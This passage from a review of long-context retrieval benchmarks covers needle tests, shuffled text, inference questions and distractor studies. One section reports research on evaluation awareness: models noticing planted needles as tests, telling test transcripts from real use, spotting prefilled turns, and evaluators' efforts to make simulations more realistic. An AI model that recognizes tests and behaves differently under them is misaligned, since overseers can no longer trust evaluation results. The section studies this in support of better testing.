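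Chroma measured how well each needle fit its haystack using embeddings, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It scored each needle's similarity to the five passages in the haystack that matched it most closely, with higher scores for closer matches.

| Haystack | Similarity of needles on the same topic | Similarity of needles on the other topic | Result |
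|---|---|---|---|
| Graham's essays | 0.529 | 0.368 | Models did better with needles on the other topic |
| Research papers | 0.654 | 0.394 | Hardly any difference |

The research papers showed almost no effect, although the two kinds of needle differed more in similarity there. If poor fit alone made a needle easy to find, the effect should have been larger among the papers than among the essays. Poor fit could still matter if needles about ranking models are slightly easier to find in any text. Among the essays, this advantage would add to the advantage of being off topic, while among the papers it would offset the other needles' advantage of being off topic. Chroma's results are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it, and Chroma says that two topics are too few for a general conclusion.

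### Whether the mismatch gives the test away

A model can also detect that it is being tested when the needle does not fit its surroundings. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (March 2024), which describes a needle test with 30 different needles and two haystacks, one of them Graham's essays. Claude 3 Opus retrieved the needle 99.4% of the time. In one answer, it quoted the needle, a sentence about the best pizza toppings, and wrote that the sentence did not fit with documents about programming languages and startups. It added that it suspected the sentence was there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

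Anthropic commented that such a contrived task could become limiting as models improved. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* offered a more modest explanation, that the model had learned about needle tests from its training data and recognized the pattern. The difference matters little for test design, because under either explanation the model could tell the needle from the haystack by its topic. Anthropic did not say how often this happened. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), a small developer's report on its own model, describes the same behavior as frequent at the longest lengths but also gives no rate.

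Researchers have since measured how well models recognize tests in general, though not tests with padded contexts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript is rated more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. Li and colleagues also searched for the set of questions that best drew out this ability in each of six models. For four of the six, the best set included a question about whether the interaction seemed to have emerged naturally, with spontaneous phrasing and reactive follow-ups, which is close to the definition of an organic context. The scores are more like an upper limit than a measure of ordinary behavior, since a model that can spot a test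 when asked may not think about it otherwise.

The cues seem to vary with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted the reasons six small models gave for calling something a test. Below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting, such as multiple-choice options, or artificial-looking names and inputs. Near 12 billion parameters, this share fell to about 60%, and most of the rest came from recognizing a benchmark or working out what the prompt was for. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer.

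Models can also detect prefilled histories. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models can do better than chance at distinguishing their own earlier output from turns that someone else inserted or edited, sometimes from superficial cues such as style and formatting.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated sessions more convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, they gave models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one from a simulated safety test, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the simulation in 10% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2%. When the simulator revised each of its steps using criticism from the tested model, these figures rose to 26% and 7%, still far below the 50% expected if the models could not tell the two apart.

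Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from real coding sessions instead. They cut each session partway through and had a language model play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. A judge model then compared transcripts with other real sessions. It preferred the continuations 42% of the time, the original sessions 43% of the time, and scenarios that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. The near tie is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because the judge also saw the real part of each transcript, and 92% of the variation in the scores depended on which session the transcript came from. Small slips in the new part could still stand out. In one run, the tested model Kimi K3 commented that an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value", much as Claude reacted to the pizza toppings.

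None of these studies measured whether a model's score changes when it recognizes a padded context as a test. In plain retrieval this may not matter, because a model that suspects someone planted the pizza sentence has already found it. It could matter more in tests of what a model refuses to do.

### Ordered and shuffled text

Chroma tested flow by shuffling the sentences of each haystack, which kept the length and topic the same. Chroma reasoned that a needle should be easier to notice in an intact essay, where it interrupts the argument, than among shuffled sentences, where every sentence is equally out of place.

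Models instead did better on the shuffled text. This pattern held across all 18 models and every combination of needle and haystack, whether or not the needle matched the haystack's topic. Chroma plots the average scores but does not discuss the size of the difference, so the direction of the effect is better established than its importance. Chroma did not look for a mechanism and only suggests that a text's structure may influence how a model distributes its attention.

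Chroma's needles were sentences added to the text, even when they matched its topic. *Beyond the Haystack* (Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts that were already part of the document. It used U.S. court opinions published after July 1, 2024, later than the training data of the five models tested. The models had to say whether the court affirmed or reversed the earlier decision, whether the opinion mentioned a certain author, and whether it cited a certain case. For the citation task, the researchers faked half of the citations by swapping digits in real ones.

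Each model read the opinions in their original order, with local shuffling (only within a small neighborhood), and with global shuffling (across the whole document). The table gives accuracy in percent. Without the opinion, the models scored about 50%.

| Model | Original order | Local shuffling | Global shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 60.7 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.5 | 65.2 | 89.3 |
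| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 55.9 | 80.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.8 | 73.6 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.0 | 69.7 | 90.3 |

Global shuffling raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, which agrees with Chroma's result. Local shuffling lowered it by 10 to 13 points, so a text that flows less is not always easier to search. Chroma only tried shuffling the whole haystack, so it would have missed such a drop. The advantage of global shuffling also grew with length. Gemini's error rate rose about three times as fast in intact opinions as in globally shuffled ones.

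This short workshop paper has only 62 to 100 cases per task and omits some important details. Srikumar and colleagues do not say whether global shuffling moves whole sentences or single words. Shuffling words would break up a citation such as "2015 UT 45", which should make the citation task harder, so the high scores would be hard to explain. They also describe fakes only for the citation task. If the right answer in the author task was usually yes, a model that said yes more readily to scrambled text would appear to remember names better.

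### Sentences, scrambled words and random tokens

Shuffling sentences leaves each one readable, but shuffling words or tokens breaks up the sentences themselves, and models clearly process the result differently from ordinary text. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measured how much models rely on general word frequency to predict the next word. In ordinary Wikipedia passages, this reliance fell as the passage went on and then leveled off, but it stayed high throughout when the tokens of the same passages were shuffled. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models all showed this pattern.

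Attention also changes when text is scrambled. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how different models spread their attention over the same text. In one family of models, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. The scrambled texts covered fewer characters than the real ones, so only the difference between real text and shuffled words is reliable.

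Neither work measured whether models could find a hidden fact. The closest evidence is Liu's lookup test with neutral filler, but it had no version with ordinary prose, so it cannot show whether a hidden fact is harder to find in real language than in random tokens.

### How the findings fit together

Models scored better on shuffled essays, even though a needle should stand out more in an intact one. These results do not necessarily contradict the idea that models use a shortcut, finding the needle because it is out of place. A needle can be out of place because it is off topic or because it interrupts an argument, and the experiments did not all vary the same one.

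| Comparison | Fit | Flow | Number of similar statements | Easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, biographies or essays | Differs | Differs | Differs | Essays |
| Sileo, matching lines or essay sentences | Differs | Absent in both | Differs | Essay sentences |
| Chroma, same or other topic | Differs | Same | Not controlled | Other topic among essays, no clear winner among papers |
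| Chroma, original or shuffled | Same | Differs | Same | Shuffled |
| Srikumar and colleagues, original or globally shuffled | Same | Differs | Same | Shuffled |

LongBioBench's "coherent" haystack has little flow, because nothing connects one biography to the next. The essays that replaced it do flow, yet they were easier to search. Chroma found that flow makes retrieval harder. If that also holds when the needles are biographies, the needle's poor fit with the essays and the absence of similar statements must together have outweighed any harm from flow. It remains unclear how much each of these two factors contributed.

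The same distinction might explain why Levy and colleagues usually saw more harm from book passages than from paragraphs of similar questions, the reverse of what the shortcut would lead us to expect. Flow could be responsible, since book passages have it and paragraphs from separate questions do not connect to each other. Levy and colleagues did not test this by shuffling the books.

The explanations for why flow should matter are conjectures. Srikumar and colleagues propose that models read an intact text, using each sentence to interpret the next, but only search a thoroughly scrambled one for the words in the question. Local shuffling would then be the worst case because it disrupts the reading without prompting a search. This matches the scores, but they inferred the two modes from the pattern in those scores and have no separate evidence for them.

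Competition for attention, as Liu describes it, is another possible explanation. It applies fairly naturally to fit, since a question about someone's hobby presumably draws much more attention to other biographies than to essays. It would also explain the effect of flow only if sentences drew more attention away from the needle in their original order than when shuffled. Liu did not compare ordered and shuffled prose, and neither Chroma nor Srikumar and colleagues measured attention. Measuring the needle's share of attention in both versions of Chroma's haystacks would test this explanation directly, at least with open-weight models.

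In an agent's working session, details normally fit their surroundings and the text flows. For example, a file path in a command's output looks like hundreds of other file paths and follows from what the agent just did. If the retrieval results carry over, such a detail should be harder to find than a sentence about pizza toppings among essays of the same total length. The results do not suggest that shuffling a session would help, because an error message means little without the command that produced it, whereas Chroma's needles make sense on their own.

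## Questions that need inference instead of word matching

A model can spot a needle that looks out of place, and it can usually also find the needle by matching words in the question. Kamradt's question about San Francisco, for example, repeats several of the needle's words. Word matching often fails outside tests because, as Chroma points out, people who ask an agent to search a large body of text rarely supply the exact keywords of the passage they need.

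### Removing the shared words

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a needle test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. In one item, which Chroma quotes, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The answer is Yuki, because Kiasma is in Helsinki. The needle does not contain the word "Helsinki", so the model must supply the museum's location itself and apply it to one sentence among thousands.

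Some questions need two such steps. If the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, working out who has been to Dresden takes one step, and working out who has been to the state of Saxony takes two. Other items concern diet. For example, a character says he has been vegan for years, and the tester asks who cannot eat fish-based meals.

Modarressi and colleagues measured the share of the question's words that also appear in the needle. It was about 90% in the ordinary needle test, 57% in RULER's simple retrieval tasks and 7% in NoLiMa.

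The test has 58 pairs of needles and questions. Its haystacks are snippets from ten books, joined in random order. Modarressi and colleagues removed sentences with words too similar to those in the questions. They also ran Llama 3.3 70B over the books in small pieces to flag anything that might answer a question, then checked the flagged passages by hand. They put each needle at 26 depths in five haystacks, which makes 7,540 trials at each context length.

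They tested 12 models. For each pair, they took the model's best result across 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, then averaged these results to get the model's base score. Choosing the best of three makes the base score slightly too high, so the later drops look a little larger than they are. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models, all long since replaced by newer ones.

| Model | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
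|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.9 | 66.3 | 39.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 14.2 |

On NoLiMa, 10 of the 12 models scored less than half of their base score at 32,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had an effective length of 32,000 tokens on RULER but only 2,000 on NoLiMa, even though NoLiMa's pass mark for this model was lower.

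### Whether the missing words cause the drop

Modarressi and colleagues put the shared words back in two ways to see whether the task became easy again, both times with Llama 3.3 70B. In the direct version, the question names the thing in the needle, such as the opera house. In the multiple-choice version, the question still requires the inference but lists four characters' names, one of which is in the needle. The table gives accuracy in percent at 32,000 tokens.

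| Question | No shared words | With four names to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Two steps | 25.9 | 87.2 |
| Direct | – | – |

Neither column applies to the direct question, which shares the needle's words and lists no names. Llama answered it correctly 98.5% of the time.

Multiple choice also makes guessing easier, but not by enough to explain these gains. If the model had known the answer to 25.9% of the two-step questions and picked a name at random for the rest, it would have scored about 44%. It scored 87.2%, so having a name to search for evidently helped it find the right sentence.

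Models perform worse when the question's keyword also appears in an irrelevant sentence. Modarressi and colleagues added one such sentence, for example one saying that the daily newspaper had an article about Dresden, and GPT-4o's effective context length fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

They also tested whether accuracy fell because the needle was farther from the question. They kept the needle within the last 2,000 tokens and added text only further back, so the distance stayed the same as the context grew. Accuracy on two-step questions still fell substantially.

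Modarressi and colleagues attribute NoLiMa's results to the attention mechanism, though they did not measure attention. In the invented example of attention share, the needle's share is 0.96 among 1,000 filler tokens that each score 10 below it, but 0.41 among 32,000 such tokens. A weak match between question and needle could therefore be harmless in a short text but cause errors in a long one, which resembles the pattern in those results.

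Letting the model reason before answering helped only somewhat. With a few sentences of reasoning, Llama's accuracy on two-step questions at 32,000 tokens rose from 25.9% to 34.3%. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 99.9% in short contexts but only 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. However, Modarressi and colleagues limited reasoning models to 1,536 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. That was plenty in short contexts but may have been too little to work through a long text piece by piece.

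### The objection about world knowledge

Chroma objects that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge, such as the location of a museum. A wrong answer could mean that the model failed to find the sentence or failed to connect it to the question.

Most models answered the same questions well in short contexts, so missing knowledge cannot explain why they do worse in longer ones. Chroma's objection about what the test measures is still fair. Recalling a fact about Kiasma while searching a long text may be harder than recognizing a paraphrase, and NoLiMa does not measure the two separately.

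*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) reduced the need for outside knowledge by stating the connecting fact elsewhere in the text. The paper used only NoLiMa's diet questions, with a true fact added in one version and a false one in another, for example that black coffee contains milk. Average accuracy was 76.2% with true facts and 69.2% with false ones, so models usually gave the expected answer even when the added fact contradicted what they had learned in training.

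This does not prove that the models used the added fact. When asked to cite the lines behind its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 64.6% of the time and the connecting fact only 21.4% of the time. It may have used a different shortcut, picking the one character in the book who mentioned a dietary restriction.

### Needles of graded similarity

Chroma's own experiment avoids the problem by varying how closely the needle resembles the question. One question asks for the best writing advice the user got from a college classmate. Eight needles answer it, but some are worded much more like the question than others. Chroma scored each needle's resemblance to the question with five embedding models and averaged the scores. The averages ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. Another eight needles, about search-ranking models, answer a question about the best fast model for scientific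 texts. Their averages ranged from 0.521 to 0.829.

In short contexts, the better models did well with all the needles. As the context grew, performance fell faster for the needles less similar to the question. Chroma concludes that the less similar needles are not intrinsically too hard, since models can handle them when there is little other text.

That conclusion needs some care because two needles can both score near 100% in a short context even if one is much harder, which hides the difference between them. Embeddings also measure similarity of meaning, so a needle with a low similarity score may be a vaguer answer as well as a differently worded one. Chroma's experiment therefore provides less evidence than NoLiMa about shared words in particular. It supports the broader claim that a long context hurts more when the connection between question and answer is weaker.

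### Answers that depend on many parts of the context

In NoLiMa, the model needs only one sentence from the context, while in other tests the answer depends on several parts of it.

Latent List comes from *Michelangelo*, a set of long-context tests from 2024. The model reads a sequence of operations on a Python list and answers a question about the resulting list. If the list starts as [4, 9] and the program appends 2 and then reverses the list, the result is [2, 9, 4], which doesn't appear on any line of the program.

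Padding makes the program longer without changing the number of operations that matter. The padding can be print statements, which don't change the list, or operations that cancel out, such as appending 7 and then removing it. Chroma reports that the canceling operations harmed performance more than the print statements did.

The likely reason is that a model can dismiss a print statement immediately, but has to check both an append and the removal that follows it to know that they cancel. A coding agent that makes an edit and then reverts it leaves similar padding in its context.

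MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) uses a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times. The user might ask for a poem about rain eight times, among many other requests, and the model must then reproduce the third poem. Searching for "poem about rain" matches all eight, so the model also has to keep track of their order. The tester supplies the whole conversation as a prefilled history.

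GraphWalks gives the model a long list of one-way links between random codes. With letters in place of codes, the list might contain A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E. If asked which codes are two steps from A, the model first looks up A to find B and C, then looks those up to find D and E. Each lookup is a plain word match, but only the first uses a code from the question, so the model has to work out what to search for next.

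### Longer inputs that are also harder tasks

These tests differ in what happens to the task as the input grows. In GraphWalks, the network grows too, so the search may involve more lookups. Suppose a model gets each lookup right 99% of the time, whatever the length. It will complete ten lookups without a mistake 90% of the time, but a hundred only 37% of the time. Its score would fall as the network grew even if length did it no harm at all. (GraphWalks gives credit for partly correct answers, so the actual fall would be gentler.)

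A tester could separate the two effects by keeping the part of the network around the starting point fixed and adding links only in an unconnected part. Latent List with print statements uses the same principle. With canceling operations, some of the difficulty again grows with length, even though the number of relevant operations stays the same.

MRCR is somewhere in between. It has eight matching requests at every length, so the model never has more than eight candidates. But if the added turns include poems about snow and stories about rain, the model has more near-matches to rule out.

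This mixing of length and difficulty is a flaw in a test meant to isolate the effect of length. It may be less of a problem in a test meant to predict performance, since a larger codebase usually has more connections to follow.

### Scores in 2026

In the newest published results, models score at or near the maximum on some of these tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives MRCR scores for conversations with eight matching requests. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, lists GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The GraphWalks scores are F1 scores, which penalize both missing codes and wrong ones. In the "parents" task, the model only has to list every code that links directly to a given one.

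| Test | Length in tokens | Newer model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests | 256,000 to 512,000 | GPT-6 Astra, 100.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 91.5 |
| MRCR, eight requests | 512,000 to 1 million | GPT-6 Astra, 96.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 73.8 |
| GraphWalks, parents | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5, 97.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, 83.3 |
| GraphWalks, search | 256,000 | Claude Mythos 5, 91.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 85.9 |
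| GraphWalks, search | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5, 79.4 | Claude Opus 4.8, 68.1 |

GPT-6 Astra has effectively solved MRCR up to half a million tokens. In the longest conversations, its error rate was about a seventh of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI reports the best score across all levels of reasoning effort, so a user who chooses a faster setting may see lower accuracy. OpenAI's models can't be ranked against Anthropic's from the table, because the two companies' scores come from different tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) present successors to these models, so the scores may understate what the newest models can do.

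On the two GraphWalks tasks at a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when it had to find direct links to a code in the question and 79.4 when it had to search outward from one. The inputs were equally long, so length alone cannot explain the 18-point gap. Following a chain of links was harder than finding many scattered matches. The search score fell from 91.1 to 79.4 as the input grew, but this drop is harder to interpret because the network grew too.

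At least part of NoLiMa also looks much easier for newer models. Banerjee and colleagues ran its diet questions in contexts of up to a million characters, or a little over 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are not among the newest models, answered every one-step question correctly at every length. At a million characters, GPT-5 got 15 of 16 two-step questions right and Gemini got 13.

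Gemini got only 11 of 16 two-step questions right at 10,000 characters, so its mistakes on them had little to do with length. Some of these questions require knowing, for example, that the dish brandade contains fish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did get worse with length, averaging 95% at up to 50,000 characters and 50% between 200,000 and 700,000.

At those longer lengths, Sonnet 4.5 still scored at least 93% on another task by Banerjee and colleagues, which required combining two facts stated outright in the text. The filler there was a list of unrelated facts instead of book text, so the results of the two tasks are not directly comparable. Still, having to combine facts was not enough to make a long context difficult for this model.

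The diet questions are probably among NoLiMa's easier ones. GPT-4o scored 69.7% on the full test at 32,000 tokens but got 29 of 32 diet questions right in a longer context of 200,000 characters. Perfect scores on the one-step diet questions therefore do not prove that newer models have solved the questions about museums and cities, which make up most of the test.

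## Related material that competes with the right answer

Modarressi and colleagues removed sentences from their haystacks that were too closely related to the questions. Real contexts aren't filtered this way. A search for one clause of a contract also returns similar clauses from other contracts, and a coding agent looking for a function also finds its tests, an older copy and several functions with nearly the same name. Tests padded with neutral filler lack these distractors.

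### Four near misses

Chroma wrote four distractors by hand for its question about the best writing advice from a college classmate. The right answer is to write every week, and each distractor fails to answer the question because of a single detail. One reads, "The best writing tip I received from my college professor was to write everyday." Another gives the classmate's worst advice. A third gives the best advice from a classmate but adds at the end that this was in high school. The last gives advice that the writer once thought was the college classmate's best but no longer does.

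Chroma used a needle worded much like the question, so models usually found it when there were no distractors. One distractor at a random position lowered accuracy, all four together lowered it further, and the loss grew with the length of the haystack. Chroma plots these effects without giving exact numbers.

Among research papers, the sentence about high school was the most harmful of the four, and wrong answers drew most often on it and on the sentence about the classmate's worst advice. The high-school sentence fits the question until its last few words, so a model that stops comparing too early would accept it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the second word of the classmate sentence is "worst".

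Models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models gave the most confident wrong answers. Both count as errors in an accuracy score, but an agent that reports a missing setting can open the file again, while one that picks the wrong value will probably go on to use it.

### Raising the share of related passages

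Chroma never used more than four distractors, however long the haystack. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, kept the context length fixed and varied how much of the context was related to the question. Each context contained the passage with the answer, and distractor passages of about 100 to 150 tokens filled the rest. A share p of the distractors were "hard" passages, which Gao and colleagues found in Wikipedia with BM25, a search method that ranks text by the words it shares with the question. They had GPT-4o-mini discard any that contained the answer. The other distractors were either "easy" (the familiar grass-and-sky sentences) or random pieces of Wikipedia.

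They raised p from 0% to 100% in 12 steps, at six context lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The questions came from four existing sets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (quiz questions), PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). Four open-weight models with 1 to 80 billion parameters answered 200 questions in each setting, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.

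To measure how early the damage comes, Gao and colleagues define a drop ratio:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If every hard passage did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. The table gives accuracy in percent at 128,000 tokens, with the grass-and-sky sentences as the other filler.

| Model | Questions | No hard passages | 10% hard | 100% hard | Drop ratio |
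|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 68.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | Natural Questions | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | HotpotQA | 90.0 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | PopQA | 98.0 | 94.0 | 80.0 | 0.22 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the ratio of 0.58 to Qwen2.5 7B, but their reported accuracies give that ratio for Llama. Differences of a few points are noise, since the same all-hard condition, run twice on Llama at 4,000 tokens, gave 82.5% and 85.0%.

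In most of these cases, half or more of the total loss came with the first tenth of the hard passages. PopQA is an exception, and the pattern can also disappear in short contexts. At 4,000 tokens, Llama scored 89.0% on Natural Questions with no hard passages and 89.5% with a tenth of them. A tenth is only about three passages at that length, compared with about a hundred at 128,000 tokens, so the share of hard passages alone does not determine the loss.

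*UTILMEM* (2026), a test of how models use long-term conversational memory, reports that the first few distractors caused most of the decline in performance and that going beyond about ten caused comparatively little further decline.

### Why the first few passages cost the most

Gao and colleagues explain the early drop with the same attention-share formula that Liu uses, but they sort the competing tokens into groups. The share of attention on the right passage is

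share(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

The 1 is the weight of the right passage, and the other terms give the weight of competing text as multiples of it. The distractors would have a combined weight of a if they were all weak (easy or random) and b if they were all hard. The weight of everything else, such as the question and the instructions, is c.

We can calculate a and b from the attention scores. A weak token that scores w lower than a token in the right passage gets e^(−w) times as much weight, and a hard token that scores h lower gets e^(−h) times as much. With T distractor tokens for every token in the right passage, a = T × e^(−w) and b = T × e^(−h). Gao and colleagues use the total number of distractor tokens for T, which makes a and b too large by the same factor but leaves their ratio correct.

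Take a = 1, b = 64 and c = 0:

| Hard share p | Bottom of the fraction | Attention share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 + 0.99 + 0.64 = 2.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1 + 0.9 + 6.4 = 8.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 + 32 = 33.5 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 1 + 64 = 65 | 0.015 |

Each extra tenth of hard passages adds 6.3 to the denominator. The first tenth raises it from 2 to 8.3, which cuts the right passage's share of attention by three quarters. The last tenth raises it from 58.7 to 65, which cuts the remaining share by only a tenth. In general, the slope of the curve is −(b − a) × share², so the curve is steepest where the right passage's share is largest. In this example, it falls about a thousand times as fast at p = 0 as at p = 1.

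Gao and colleagues measured the scores in Llama 3.1 8B, using the attention heads that respond most to the right passage. Hard passages scored about 2 to 3 below the right passage, and the grass-and-sky sentences scored about 7 to 10 below it. The average gap between the two kinds of distractor was 5.83, so a hard token received about 340 times as much attention as an easy one. The ratio of 64 in the example is cautious because it corresponds to roughly the smallest gap they found, which occurred when 90% of the passages were hard.

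Accuracy need not closely follow the attention that the formula describes. Liu found that one small model gave good answers until the needle's share of attention fell to about 0.35. A model that starts well above such a threshold could therefore lose much of its attention to the needle before making mistakes, which might explain the slow start on PopQA. Gao and colleagues also tried to sharpen Llama's attention by lowering the softmax temperature, which should favor the highest-scoring passage. Accuracy got worse at every proportion of hard passages. They suspect that the change disrupted a model trained at the normal temperature. The experiment does not support the claim that lost attention causes the errors.

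### Consequences for a test with neutral filler

A needle test with neutral filler measures accuracy at p = 0, where no passages are hard. Real contexts are least likely to fall at this end of the curve, and it is also where a small change in content can matter most. On TriviaQA at 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B scored 81.0% when the filler was sentences about grass and sky, and 63.0% when 1% of the passages, or about ten, were hard. Qwen3-Next 80B fell from 99.5% to 95.5%, which is nine times as many errors.

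A test at p = 20% would be much more informative about other contexts. Llama 3.1 8B lost 13.5 points on TriviaQA between 0% and 20%, and only 5 more between 20% and 100%. A tester who doesn't know how much related text a session contains would therefore do better to include a moderate amount than none. This advice rests on question answering with Wikipedia passages, and Gao and colleagues did not test code or conversations with many turns.

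### Shortening the context or cleaning it

Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of filtering out passages. In one experiment, they started with a context of about 131,000 tokens, made up of 80% hard and 20% random passages, and removed hard ones in steps. In the other, they started with 20% hard and 80% random passages and removed random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until 47,000 tokens remained. The two accuracies diverged only at 27,000 tokens, when 3% of the passages were hard in the first context and 97% in the second. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly because it shortens the context, which seems to contradict Liu's finding that neutral text barely reduces accuracy.

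The equal gains are weaker evidence that length is the cause than they appear. At 47,000 tokens, the two contexts had nearly the same mixture, with 44% and 56% hard passages. They also began on the flat part of the curve, where 20% and 80% hard passages lower accuracy by similar amounts. Contexts that start at similar accuracy and end with similar contents will show similar gains whether or not length is the cause.

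In another experiment, Gao and colleagues held the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80% while they shortened the context, and the three curves largely overlapped. But shortening the context at a constant share also reduces the number of hard passages. At 80%, the hard text shrank from about 105,000 tokens to about 22,000. In their formula, a and b both shrink in proportion to the distractor text, so the right passage gains attention because it has fewer competitors.

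The gain from removing random passages is harder to explain this way, since the amount of hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens throughout. But removing them did more than shorten the context, because random Wikipedia passages themselves lower accuracy. With no hard passages, Llama scored 70.0% on HotpotQA among 128,000 tokens of repeated sentences but 49.0% among random passages, almost as low as the 48.0% it scored among hard ones.

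The tables of Gao and colleagues also directly compare how length affects accuracy when the context is filled with different kinds of text. The figures are percent accuracy on Natural Questions, first at 4,000 tokens and then at 128,000.

| Model | Repeated sentences | Random passages | Hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 → 87.0 | 88.5 → 82.5 | 82.5 → 62.0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 93.0 → 91.5 | 94.0 → 91.5 | 88.0 → 77.5 |
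| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5 → 68.0 | 78.5 → 44.5 | 74.0 → 32.5 |

Adding 124,000 tokens of repeated sentences lowered the first two models' scores by almost nothing, as Liu would predict, while adding the same amount of hard text lowered them by 10 to 20 points. Much of the disagreement thus comes from using "length" in two senses, one of which includes competing text. However, Qwen2.5 7B lost 16.5 points even with repeated sentences, so neutral text can also lower a model's score.

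Arjmandi ran a cleaner test of shortening on MRCR, keeping all the matching requests and their replies but cutting other turns until a quarter of the prompt remained. If length were lowering the scores, this should have raised them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.11 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.06, though the Opus change was within the noise. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.20, but with only 50 prompts that difference isn't reliable either. On GraphWalks, Arjmandi removed links that the search could never reach, and none of four models changed by more than the noise. Typical prompts had about 50,000 tokens for MRCR and 68,000 for GraphWalks, so these results cover moderately long contexts.

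Arjmandi also cut the middle out of the same prompts without checking what was there. Only 26% of the MRCR prompts still contained the request and reply that the model needed, and the scores of Sonnet and Opus collapsed. Researchers who shorten contexts this way may mistake the effect of deleting the answers for a benefit of long contexts.

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) varied the competition while keeping the length fixed. They gave two small models 20 snippets of 50 words each, about 1,500 tokens in total. One snippet contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the closest matches that BM25 found. In the control, 15 of those 19 were replaced with snippets from far down the search results. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

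| Model | Answer snippet alone | With 19 close matches | With 4 close and 15 distant matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

Replacing most of the close matches recovered only 15% to 21% of the loss. Qwen's gain could be noise on this measure, though it was clearer when partly correct answers counted. The small recovery fits the flat part of the curve, because four close matches among 19 still make up 21%. It could also mean that any 19 extra snippets do harm. Repantis and colleagues did not test a version with 19 distant matches, which would have distinguished between these explanations. With 80-word snippets, Qwen's exact score did not recover at all.

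Other comparisons at equal size also suggest that related material does more harm than unrelated material, though some of them are weak. *MUDDLE* (2026) matched related and random documents for length and found that the related ones lowered GPT-5 mini's score more, while the random ones barely changed it. The effect was small and varied between models. On NoLiMa's questions, *UNREAL* (2026) found that distractors chosen by a search did more harm than the same number of random ones, and that the gap widened as more distractors were added.

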